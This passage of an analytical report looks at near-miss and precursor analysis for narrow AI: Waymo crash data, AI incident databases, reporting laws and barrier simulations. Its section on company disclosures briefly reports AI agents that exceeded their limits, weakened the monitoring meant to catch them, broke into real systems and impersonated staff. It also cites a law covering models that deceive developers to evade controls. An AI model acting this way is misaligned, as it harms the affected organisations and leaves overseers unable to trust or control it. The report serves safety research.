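| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | 862 | 155 |

Alvarez gives 45 serious crashes avoided instead of 47, which makes little difference. Serious crashes here include any fatal ones. Because there were only three, the true reduction could be from about 82% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. A reduction of 82% would still be a large improvement.

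Deaths may have fallen by 94% too, but the table shows why a fixed ratio between less and more severe crashes is unreliable here. About 1 in 17 injury crashes is serious among human drivers, compared with about 1 in 50 for Waymo. If deaths had fallen by 94%, Waymo would need to drive about 4.6 billion miles without a death to demonstrate it, which would take about two more decades at the current pace.

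Waymo does not decide alone which crashes to count, which is an important strength of the crash data. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo (2025) uses these reports for its comparisons but leaves out cities with too few miles, such as Mountain View, where the company had reported two crashes, both with only property damage. The federal order covers only crashes, however, so a car that stops an inch from a pedestrian usually leaves no public record.

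### From near crashes to a crash rate

Road-safety researchers call near misses conflicts and have several measures for them. The most common is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. For paths that cross, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

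Analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate a crash rate from these measurements. They record the shortest time to collision in each encounter and keep the encounters in which it falls below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution, which insurers use to model large losses, to the amounts by which these times fall below the threshold. In a crash, the time to collision falls to zero, so they use the fitted distribution to estimate the probability of a 1.5-second shortfall.

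Suppose a fleet has 2,000 such encounters per million miles, and the scale of the fitted curve is 0.3 seconds. The estimated number of crashes then depends on the shape parameter ξ:

| ξ | Share of encounters that end in a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 150 | 13 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| −0.2 | none | 0 |

If the shape parameter is −0.2, the curve's upper limit is exactly 1.5 seconds, so the estimated probability of a crash is zero. With 2,000 encounters, an estimate of −0.1 has a standard error of about 0.02, which gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 5 crashes per million miles. With 100 encounters, the range would include zero.

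Researchers can test the method by comparing its estimates with actual crashes. In a 2006 paper, *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko used post-encroachment times to estimate right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They found what they called a promising relationship with historical crash records, though they described the validation as preliminary. Such a test can only cover crashes that are common enough to count, and it does not show that the curve extends to deaths, which also depend on speed and on who is hit.

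Driverless cars would suit this method in one respect, since they continuously record the distance and speed of everything they detect. But these measurements come from the same sensors and software that drive the car. If the software does not recognise an object, the car neither brakes for it nor records a short time to collision. The data could therefore omit the encounters most likely to end in a crash, and finding them would require an independent camera or sensor.

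### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must usually stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that its bus cameras had recorded 19 such cases between the start of the school year and late November, in which nobody was hurt.

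Waymo updated its software in November and in December filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles, which for driverless cars means a software update. The Austin district said at least five of the cases happened after Waymo had told it about earlier changes. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

These cases are accident precursors whether or not a child was nearby. All 19 are failures of the same software, so they are not independent faults. If cases continue after a fix, the fix has not worked, and no probability estimate is needed to establish this.

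To score the cases, an analyst would need to know how often a child is in the car's path when it passes a bus, and how often the car would then fail to stop. Suppose there are 20 cases, a child is in the path in 1 case out of 50, and the car fails to stop for 1 child in 100. The expected number of children hit is 20 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.004. But a child who steps out from behind a bus may not be visible in time for the car to stop. If the car fails to stop half the time, the expected number is 0.2, or 50 times higher. Waymo's general record of avoiding pedestrians would not be enough to determine the failure rate, because most pedestrians do not appear from behind a bus that the car should not be passing.

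Simulations and closed-course tests with dummies could provide an estimate of the second probability. Calculating a rate would also require the exposure, which is the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, including those they handled correctly. Total mileage is a poor substitute because the cars drive most of those miles nowhere near a school bus.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

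Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that the staff fell behind and cars waited in the road.

This was a common-cause failure, because the power cut both created an unusual situation for every car in the area and overloaded the remote staff who were supposed to help. On a normal day, the staff would quickly answer a car at a single broken traffic light. Thousands of such cases would be very little evidence of what happens when hundreds of cars call within an hour, even though they would suggest that the staff were a reliable barrier. The day counts as one observation of such a surge, however many cars stopped.

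An analyst scoring this event would start with how often a city has a large power cut, an earthquake or a mobile network failure. They would then need the number of cars on the road, how many requests the staff could answer, and how long the queue would last. The most serious outcome might be a blocked ambulance or fire engine rather than a collision. Estimating that would require records of emergency routes and delays, which crash reports don't include. A stationary car adds no miles and usually causes no crash, so an event like this can leave a fleet's crash rate per mile unchanged.

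## What records of AI incidents show, 2020–2026

Public databases of AI incidents cover all kinds of AI, so they are an obvious place to look for near misses involving narrow systems. Their main source is news reports, which cover events like driverless cars stalling across a city, even if these never appear in crash statistics.

### Three public records

A nonprofit launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020, and anyone can submit a report to the database. Editors approve each report and either link it to an existing incident or open a new one (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). Near misses count as incidents, while harms that might happen in future go into a separate category called "issues". Entries range from a single fake photograph to an airliner crash. Incident 3, for example, concerns the automatic trim system on the Boeing 737 MAX.

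The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of editors to identify and classify AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. An AI system labels an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm could plausibly follow.

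Many of these hazards are not near misses. In the first two days of December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as hazards Elon Musk's warning that AI could end humanity, a forecast of collapsing asset prices, and an automated cyberattack on two Greek ministries, which defenders stopped. Only the attack was a near miss. The monitor can also list old events as new ones. An entry dated 2 December concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which had been in the news for more than a year.

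The third record, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes its events from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that a language model reads the database's reports, sorts them by type of risk and rates the harm. The tracker therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the database.

| Record | Who adds an event | Near misses | Size in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
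| AI Incident Database | The public and editors | Included | About 1,800 |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | Mixed with warnings and forecasts | About 19,600 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Nobody (it reuses the first record) | Same as the first record | 1,600 |

The OECD's total was 17,629 in mid-September and grew by about 25 events a day over the next eleven weeks. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day between May and July. The rates differ because the two sources use different definitions and methods, and neither count is necessarily close to the true number of failures.

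### The share that involves narrow systems

None of the three publishes a count of narrow systems, and any estimate depends heavily on how "narrow" is defined. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) places 18 of them (12%) in a group for robotaxis, delivery robots, surgical navigation and other systems that operate in the physical world. In the MIT tracker's data from June, 314 of 1,498 incidents (21%) are failures or limitations of an AI system, but these include incidents involving chatbots.

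The share is much larger if it includes image and voice generators. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. Many of these systems do only one kind of task, so they could count as narrow. But a deepfake used for fraud has usually worked as its user intended, so it doesn't help estimate how often systems fail by accident. Deliberate harm is also a growing part of the record. The Initiative attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those reported in 2025.

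Even the share of incidents attributed to AI failures depends on how they are classified. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, examined a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database and linked 89 of them (45%) to AI failures, about twice MIT's share. Hoffmann counts biased output as a failure and allows an incident to have several causes, while MIT puts discrimination in a separate category and assigns each incident to only one category.

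Some failures of narrow systems affected thousands of people. Hoffmann describes a testing company that used voice-recognition software to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree to invalidate a result, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. If both reviewers trusted the software too much, as Hoffmann suggests, this was a common-cause failure.

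Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. Cases like this one show that narrow systems can cause serious harm, but measuring a correlation requires knowing how many systems of each kind were in use, and the database does not include that.

### How events get into the database

Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents events that attract attention or fit current debates, because it depends on journalism. Its editors' interests also affect which incidents it includes. About 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and searched for earlier cases. He cautions that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs.

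The date of an entry can also mislead, because it may be much later than the incident. At least 13 of the 18 physical-world incidents in that batch had happened before May. One is from February 2023, when Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. A warning system is a barrier, so a precursor analyst would want to know about this failure, but it took more than three years to enter the database.

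Entries for near misses often leave out the facts needed to score them. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, but nobody was hurt. The city's notice, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives the time, the place and the number of passengers. It also shows that the service had begun that day, so it had very little operating time. A safety officer and an operator were on board, but the notice does not record whether either tried to stop the bus or had time to. Without that information, an analyst cannot tell how close the passengers came to serious injury.

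### A test against California's mandatory reports

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check the database against a more complete record. Companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method from epidemiology, where reports are also incomplete. They sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on how the number of incidents compared with the average and whether that number was rising. They did this separately for incidents from the database and for California's collision reports.

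Over 85 months, the two sets of phases matched 15.3% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months while California had at least one collision in every month. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, or one in three, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

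Some of the mismatch also comes from comparing different groups of cars, because the 75 database incidents include events outside California and events involving Teslas with a driver supervising. Still, the monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, or 0.20 when the researchers allowed two months for news to appear, and neither figure was statistically significant.

News coverage can move a measure of risk in the wrong direction, as it did for the Cruise robotaxi service. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended operations. Its collisions in California's record fell almost to zero, but the database's measure of risk rose slightly over the next six months because there was so much coverage.

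Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They argue that experts can find things in the database that an algorithm misses. That is plausible, but finding these three events was an easy test because people who follow the industry already knew about them. The events also mark changes in the number of cars on the road, and the researchers acknowledge that these events do not show whether each car became safer.

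### Ratings of how serious incidents were

The severity ratings in the same study assess national-security impact, which is a poor guide to injuries, so they cannot support a claim that driverless-car incidents are mostly harmless. Of the 75 car incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and 3 substantial, which puts 96% in the lowest two categories and none in the severe category. The database includes the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018, but neither is among the three substantial incidents. One of those three concerns allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

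The MIT tracker also rates ten types of harm, including physical injury and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how well eight language models assign these ratings. Two experts independently rated ten incidents for all ten types of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement was only 0.31 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several of the models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least that well.

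This was a low standard, because the experts' first ratings were compared with each other, whereas the models' ratings were compared with those the experts settled on after discussion. Those final ratings probably contain fewer mistakes, which makes them easier for a good model to match. When assigning incidents to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The best model reached the human level after MIT's team rewrote the instructions, but the team used the same ten incidents to improve and test them. They plan to set aside other incidents for future checks.

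*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that in earlier spot checks, the tracker's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents. Errors like these have little effect on broad patterns but can greatly distort counts of rare disasters. Suppose 10 of the tracker's 1,600 incidents are truly catastrophic, and the model wrongly gives the top rating to 1% of the rest. That adds about 16 false catastrophes, more than the number of real ones.

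*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, September 2026) measured how concentrated each type of harm was in 1,498 incidents, but its measure does not show whether the harms have a heavy tail. The study counted how many incidents had each severity rating from 1 to 5, then applied a version of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, to those counts. The result is high whenever most incidents share a rating, even if that rating is "negligible". For blockchain exploits, concentration meant instead that a small share of events caused most of the losses.

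Environmental harm ranked first, with an index of 0.461. The formula would give 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, so nearly all the incidents have the same environmental rating. It must be the lowest one, because environmental harm ranks last on the study's separate measure of severity. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not mean greater severity. They still suggest that the highest-ranked types of harm may deserve closer examination, but the index gives no reason to start with those.

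To learn whether a few events cause most of the harm, researchers would need amounts, such as deaths or dollars. Even then, they would have few severe losses to study, because only ten of the 1,498 incidents have the top rating for direct financial harm. An estimate of the shape parameter ξ from ten losses would have a standard error of about 0.6 if the true value were 1, which is too large to show whether the average loss is finite.

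### Why more incidents need not mean more risk

The number of recorded incidents has risen quickly. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by RockCyber, gives 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Three things determine such a count:

recorded incidents = amount of use × events per unit of use × share of events that someone records

An invented fleet of delivery robots shows what can happen when all three change.

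| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 1 million | 4 million |
| Collisions per million miles | 100 | 50 |
| Collisions | 100 | 200 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 4% |
| *Recorded incidents* | *2* | *8* |

The number of recorded incidents quadruples even though the risk per mile halves. Pedestrians still face twice as many collisions in total. A reader could not work out the fall in risk per mile or the rise in collisions from the bottom row.

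Abraham and colleagues divided 39 database incidents involving real driverless cars by the 23.4 million miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024, which gives an average of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly level while the rate per mile fell, which they interpret as a sign that growing use explains the incidents. The evidence for a falling rate is weak, because the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27) and the mileage data do not cover the incidents that happened outside California.

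Most AI systems have no measure of use comparable to a car's mileage. When the same researchers studied deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of all AI news, and notes that this share has fallen. But the share can fall simply because journalists write more about AI companies' profits.

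These distinctions are easily lost. Abraham and colleagues describe an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Medical devices and stock exchanges

Some industries record failures of narrow systems without calling them AI incidents. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. This second rule makes some near-miss reports compulsory, which the people who run the three AI records cannot do. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database called MAUDE, usually with the device's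 name and an account of what happened.

Incident 1528 in the AI Incident Database concerns TruDi, an AI-enabled navigation system for sinus surgery that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke in May 2023. Editors added the incident three years later. An analyst who wanted to know whether it was an isolated case could search the FDA's reports for other malfunctions of the same device, including harmless ones. The analyst still could not calculate a rate, because the reports do not give the number of operations and hospitals do not report every problem. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates. There is also no reliable way to identify all the devices that use AI.

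Regulation SCI, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2014, requires US stock exchanges and clearing houses to report failures. They must notify the commission immediately when an important system breaks down or an intruder gets in, and send a written notice within 24 hours describing the systems involved, the likely effect on the market and the steps taken in response. They list disruptions with little or no effect in quarterly reports, so the regulator also learns about events that stopped before they did much harm.

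These filings are much closer to what a precursor analyst needs. The response shows which barriers worked, and the number of trading days or orders could provide the exposure. But the filings are confidential, so outside researchers cannot use them in calculations. Much of the software is also conventional, so a study of narrow AI would have to decide whether to include it.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI

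In 2026, some of the most detailed public accounts of near misses with AI came from companies that develop general-purpose models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. OpenAI published a series of cases in which its agents had exceeded their limits, including some in which they weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour.

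Organisations affected by AI incidents have also published reports. In November, the research group Epoch AI described three events that occurred during tests by a safety company, Trajectory Labs. According to the AI Incident Database, AI agents tried to exploit Epoch's website and impersonated staff. Epoch had not approved the first event or been warned of it.

An analyst could place several of these events on an event tree, because the reports explain which safeguard failed and what the agent did next. In Anthropic's tests, for example, two barriers failed: first the separation between the test and the internet, then the model's own judgement about whether its targets were real. To estimate a rate, the analyst would also need the number of comparable tests that ended safely, but the companies decide what to publish.

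The reports contain little direct information about narrow systems, but they can distort comparisons with them. If developers of general-purpose models publish their near misses while operators of narrow systems keep theirs private, the narrow systems will look safer even if both kinds fail equally often.

### Two readings of the narrow record

Narrow systems have been in wide use for years, and the databases contain few disasters involving them, which is some evidence that the systems are safe. News-based databases omit most small failures, but they would hardly omit an accident that killed hundreds of people, so the absence of such accidents is more informative than any count of minor ones. Waymo's crash results also support this conclusion.

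How safe automated systems appear depends on when the record starts and what it includes. A record that starts in November 2020, when the AI Incident Database opened, leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. An analyst might exclude the crashes anyway, arguing that the trim system was ordinary software and not AI, but to be consistent would also have to exclude the many years in which ordinary autopilots flew safely. The earthquake alerts are another difficult case, because nobody can say how many people a correct warning would have saved.

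If there has been no catastrophe from narrow AI in the six years since the database opened, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one every two years worldwide. At a true rate of one per century, the chance of six years without a catastrophe would be 94%. At one per decade, it would still be 55%. The record is therefore only 1.7 times as likely under the lower rate, and someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 63%. Even this overstates the evidence, because far fewer systems were in use at the start of the period than at the end.

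The opposing view is that the record is of little use without data on exposure, the state of the barriers and compulsory reports of near misses. This explains why the database and California's collision reports differ so much on the same industry. It also fits the 737 MAX's first 17 months without a fatal crash. Strong barriers and good luck can both prevent serious accidents for a while, and news reports do not show which was responsible.

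This argument gives no reason to believe that narrow systems are especially dangerous, and it does not apply to every kind of harm. Waymo's mileage and mandatory crash reports are good evidence about ordinary injuries, which are frequent enough to count. The sceptics have the better case on catastrophes. To estimate whether these would occur once a decade or once a century, an analyst would need to know how often narrow systems have had only one working safeguard left, and the public databases rarely include that.

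## What a near-miss programme for narrow AI would need

Someone would have to deliberately record how often narrow systems have had only one working safeguard left, as the US nuclear regulator does for reactors. A programme would start by defining the catastrophe to be prevented in each sector. It would then need compulsory reports of precursors, exposure figures, a model of the barriers, and conditional probabilities to put into the model. Independent analysts would do the scoring and repeat it after each major change to a system. Parts of this exist in 2026, but they are scattered across industries and laws.

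### Defining the catastrophe

Reactor analysts score every event against the same outcome, damage to the core. Core damage is a definite physical state at which every event tree can end, though it does not always harm the public. Driving, trading and medical systems fail in such different ways that each sector would need its own outcome.

For driverless cars, the outcome could be a single fault that kills at least ten people. A closer equivalent to core damage would be a fault that leaves at least 100 moving cars unable to brake. This would be easier to model because it does not depend on who is in the road. For automated trading, the outcome could be a loss above a fixed amount.

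California already has a legal definition of catastrophe, but it covers only the most advanced general-purpose models. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Each of the two 737 MAX crashes killed more people than that. But the model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The 737 MAX's trim system, which responded to a faulty sensor, hardly fits any of these.

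A threshold this high can leave out serious events. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm but falls below both limits. This would matter less in a near-miss programme if companies also had to report much smaller events. Reports should come from the earlier branches of the event tree, before the catastrophe at its end.

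### What AI incident laws require

Three recent laws require companies to report AI incidents, but none would give a near-miss programme much to work with.

| Law | Narrow systems | Events without harm | Usual deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Those classed as high-risk | Only some violations of fundamental rights | 15 days | From December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | None | Only deception of the developer by a model | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
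| New York's RAISE Act | None | Only deception of the developer by a model | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

California's SB 53 applies to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A driving system falls outside this definition, however much computation was used to train it. The reporting duty covers only foundation models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT, New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's, and the amended law uses the same threshold.

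California's bill originally covered more events, but legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" to answer opponents' objections. Developers now have to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if somebody is injured or dies. One category, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their monitoring might qualify, depending on how much they raised that risk.

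Article 73 does cover narrow systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses examples such as software that reads medical scans, scores credit or sorts job applications. But a malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
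- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A sudden drop in accuracy is therefore not reportable by itself. A control system failure that blacked out a city for an afternoon but left no lasting damage would not count as a disruption of infrastructure either.

Several kinds of narrow system are partly or wholly exempt. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, and does the same for some other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent duties. The Act also leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws. These exemptions avoid duplicate reports, but they spread the information across regulators who use different definitions. The reporting duty was due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July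 that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Commission wants Article 73 to provide early warning, yet it defends the harm threshold as a filter against reports that need no action. Too many reports would be a problem, but regulators can also filter them after they arrive, as US reactor analysts do when they discard about 85% of theirs at the first reading. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive on the security of essential services, already covers incidents that are merely "capable of causing" severe disruption. If automated control software nearly caused a blackout, the power company might have to report it under NIS2, but the software's maker would not have to under the AI Act.

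### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues proposed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model, and loss of control. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

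They argue that such early triggers make sense when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The last condition often does not hold for narrow systems. For example, a company that runs driverless cars usually learns of its own crashes. The better argument for early reports on narrow systems is that serious accidents are too rare to estimate a rate from.

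Two of the other criteria would also work well for narrow systems. One covers near misses that reveal a fault other systems may share. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents, which had caused limited harm but could have caused much more, met this criterion. The other groups incidents with the same root cause, as EU rules on computer failures in finance already require. Under this criterion, Waymo's 19 school bus cases in Austin would count as one cluster.

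The criteria excluded an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, even though the study labels it a near miss. That may be reasonable for a system for deciding when to involve other countries, but a sector's own programme should include smaller events.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a more flexible trigger for reporting. Before releasing an advanced general-purpose system, a company would write a structured argument that the system is safe enough. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in that argument.

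This rule would suit narrow systems at least as well, because their safety claims can be more specific. If a company claims that an automatic cut-off fails at most 1 time in 10, every failure of the cut-off weakens the claim, even in a routine test, so the rule would also catch hidden faults. However, a company could avoid most reporting by claiming very little, so a regulator would have to approve the claims first.

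A fixed list would leave less room for argument. It could include every barrier failure, in use or in a test, and every fault that reached more than, say, 100 vehicles before someone stopped it. Including tests would help avoid the gap in US reactor reports, where overlapping faults can go unnoticed.

### Exposure data

To estimate how often a barrier fails, an analyst has to know how often it was needed. For automatic braking, that is the number of times a collision was imminent, including the times when the brakes worked. California already collects mileage from companies that test driverless cars, but mileage doesn't show how often a collision was imminent.

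Companies may have much of this information in their logs, but the new AI laws do little to make them disclose it. DWT lists what New York requires developers to publish about each new model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The list does not include how much people use the model.

Even complete records from one company may contain too few misses to give a precise miss rate. Suppose a company produces two faulty software updates a year and its checks miss 5% of them. In 20 years it would have 40 faulty updates and expect to miss two. With a count that small, the miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 18%. Thirty similar companies that pooled their records would have 60 faulty updates and about three misses every year. Before combining the records, an analyst would have to confirm that the companies' checks are about equally reliable.

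### A model of the barriers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that conventional probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failures in advance. This is a poor assumption for large language models, which people use in open-ended ways. It fits some narrow systems better than others, since the steps for releasing a software update are easy to list but the situations a car can meet on a city street are not.

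The paper describes two adaptations of the conventional method. One traces paths from an AI system's characteristics to harm and estimates each risk as a band instead of a single number. The other uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. Bayesian networks can represent barriers that tend to fail together, but experts often have to supply the probabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, although researchers have not agreed on what that is.

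For narrow systems, the generic reactor models of Ayoub and colleagues may be a better template. They built one model for each of the two main reactor types, and an analyst marks any safety system that a plant lacks as failed. The pressurised-water model has 11 event trees and only 249 basic events, about 1% of the number in the Leibstadt model. It is meant to score precursors only to the nearest order of magnitude, but it scores every plant the same way. Regulators could commission a similar model for driverless cars, in which each company would enter its own barriers.

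### Scoring a faulty update

An invented fleet of driverless cars shows what one branch of such a model would contain. Each year the company writes two updates with a fault that could cause crashes across the whole fleet. Three barriers stand in the way:

- **Staged release.** The update goes to a few cars first, while engineers watch for problems. They miss 5% of faulty updates.
- **Automatic rollback.** If cars across the fleet start behaving abnormally, a program restores the old software. It fails 10% of the time.
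- **Remote halt.** Staff order every car to pull over. This fails 20% of the time.

In the right-hand column, rollback and remote halt use the same mobile connection, so the halt fails half the time when rollback has failed.

| Expected number per year | Independent barriers | Shared connection |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates | 2 | 2 |
| Missed by staged release | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rollback also fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
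| Stopped by remote halt | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Accidents | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| *Score of an update stopped only by rollback* | *0.02* | *0.05* |

Suppose an update gets through staged release but rollback stops it. With independent barriers, the score is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Updates get past staged release 0.1 times a year, so the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or one accident every 500 years. With the shared connection, the score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one accident every 200 years.

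Rollback fails after a missed update only once a century, so the company could not find the shared connection by waiting for accidents or near misses. It would have to test both barriers together. In 20 drills with rollback disabled by a realistic fault, the halt would fail about 4 times if it were independent of rollback and about 10 times if it shared the connection. If the company took seven or more failures as a sign of a shared connection, it would be right more than nine times in ten in either case.

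A figure borrowed from another industry would not be an adequate substitute. Ayoub and colleagues assume that 2% to 20% of failures in a reactor's safety system have a cause that its parallel parts share. If 20% of rollback failures also disabled the halt, the halt would fail 36% of the time after a rollback failure. The estimated accident rate would then be 0.0036 a year, still below the true rate of 0.005.

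Hidden faults can be scored too. Suppose an audit finds that rollback had not worked for 60 days, during which no faulty update reached the fleet. The expected number of faulty updates that staged release would miss in that time is 0.1 × 60/365, or 0.016. If the halt is independent, multiplying by 0.2 gives a score of about 0.003. None of the three AI laws would require the company to report this fault, because it harmed nobody.

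### Conditional probabilities from simulation

Analysts can run drills to measure how often a remote halt fails, but they can't use real people to test how often a car hits a child. They can simulate these collisions instead, although ordinary simulation is inefficient when accidents are rare. If 1 run in 10,000 ends in a crash, 4,000 runs will probably produce no crashes.

Splitting is a way of concentrating the work on dangerous runs. The analyst chooses a series of danger levels, such as a car coming within 10 metres of a child, then 5 metres, then 2 metres, then hitting the child. The computer runs the simulation from the start and records the share of runs that reach the first level. It copies those runs and continues each copy with different random events, to see what share reaches the next level. It repeats this until some runs end in an accident. The accident probability is the product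 of the shares:

P(accident) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(accident, given the last level)

If 1 run in 10 passes each of the four stages, the estimated chance of passing all four is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs at each stage, or 4,000 in total, the random error in this estimate is about 20% at best. Ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision. In practice, the error in the staged estimate is somewhat larger because copies of the same run resemble each other.

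An analyst can score a real near miss by starting the simulation at the moment a barrier failed. The car's log supplies the positions and speeds at that moment, and the simulator varies what happens next. For a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, it could vary when a child steps out and how fast the child moves. The share of runs that end in a collision would be an estimate of the conditional accident probability.

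### An aircraft between two mountains

*A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, 2018) used splitting to estimate a far smaller probability. The two Boeing researchers simulated an airliner descending between two peaks with a faulty altimeter. The pilot took 30 seconds on average to notice the error and climb. The danger levels were 14 distances from the ground, from 1,000 feet down to zero.

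They estimated that the aircraft would hit the ground about 2.4 times in 10¹⁸ flights with the fault, with a statistical uncertainty of roughly a factor of 150 either way. Ordinary simulation could not have produced this estimate, because even at two milliseconds per flight, the speed of a simpler version of the model, one computer would need about 26 million years to produce one collision on average.

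The answer depends heavily on what the simulation includes.

| What varies | Estimated probability of hitting the ground |
|---|---|
| Altimeter error and pilot's reaction time | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
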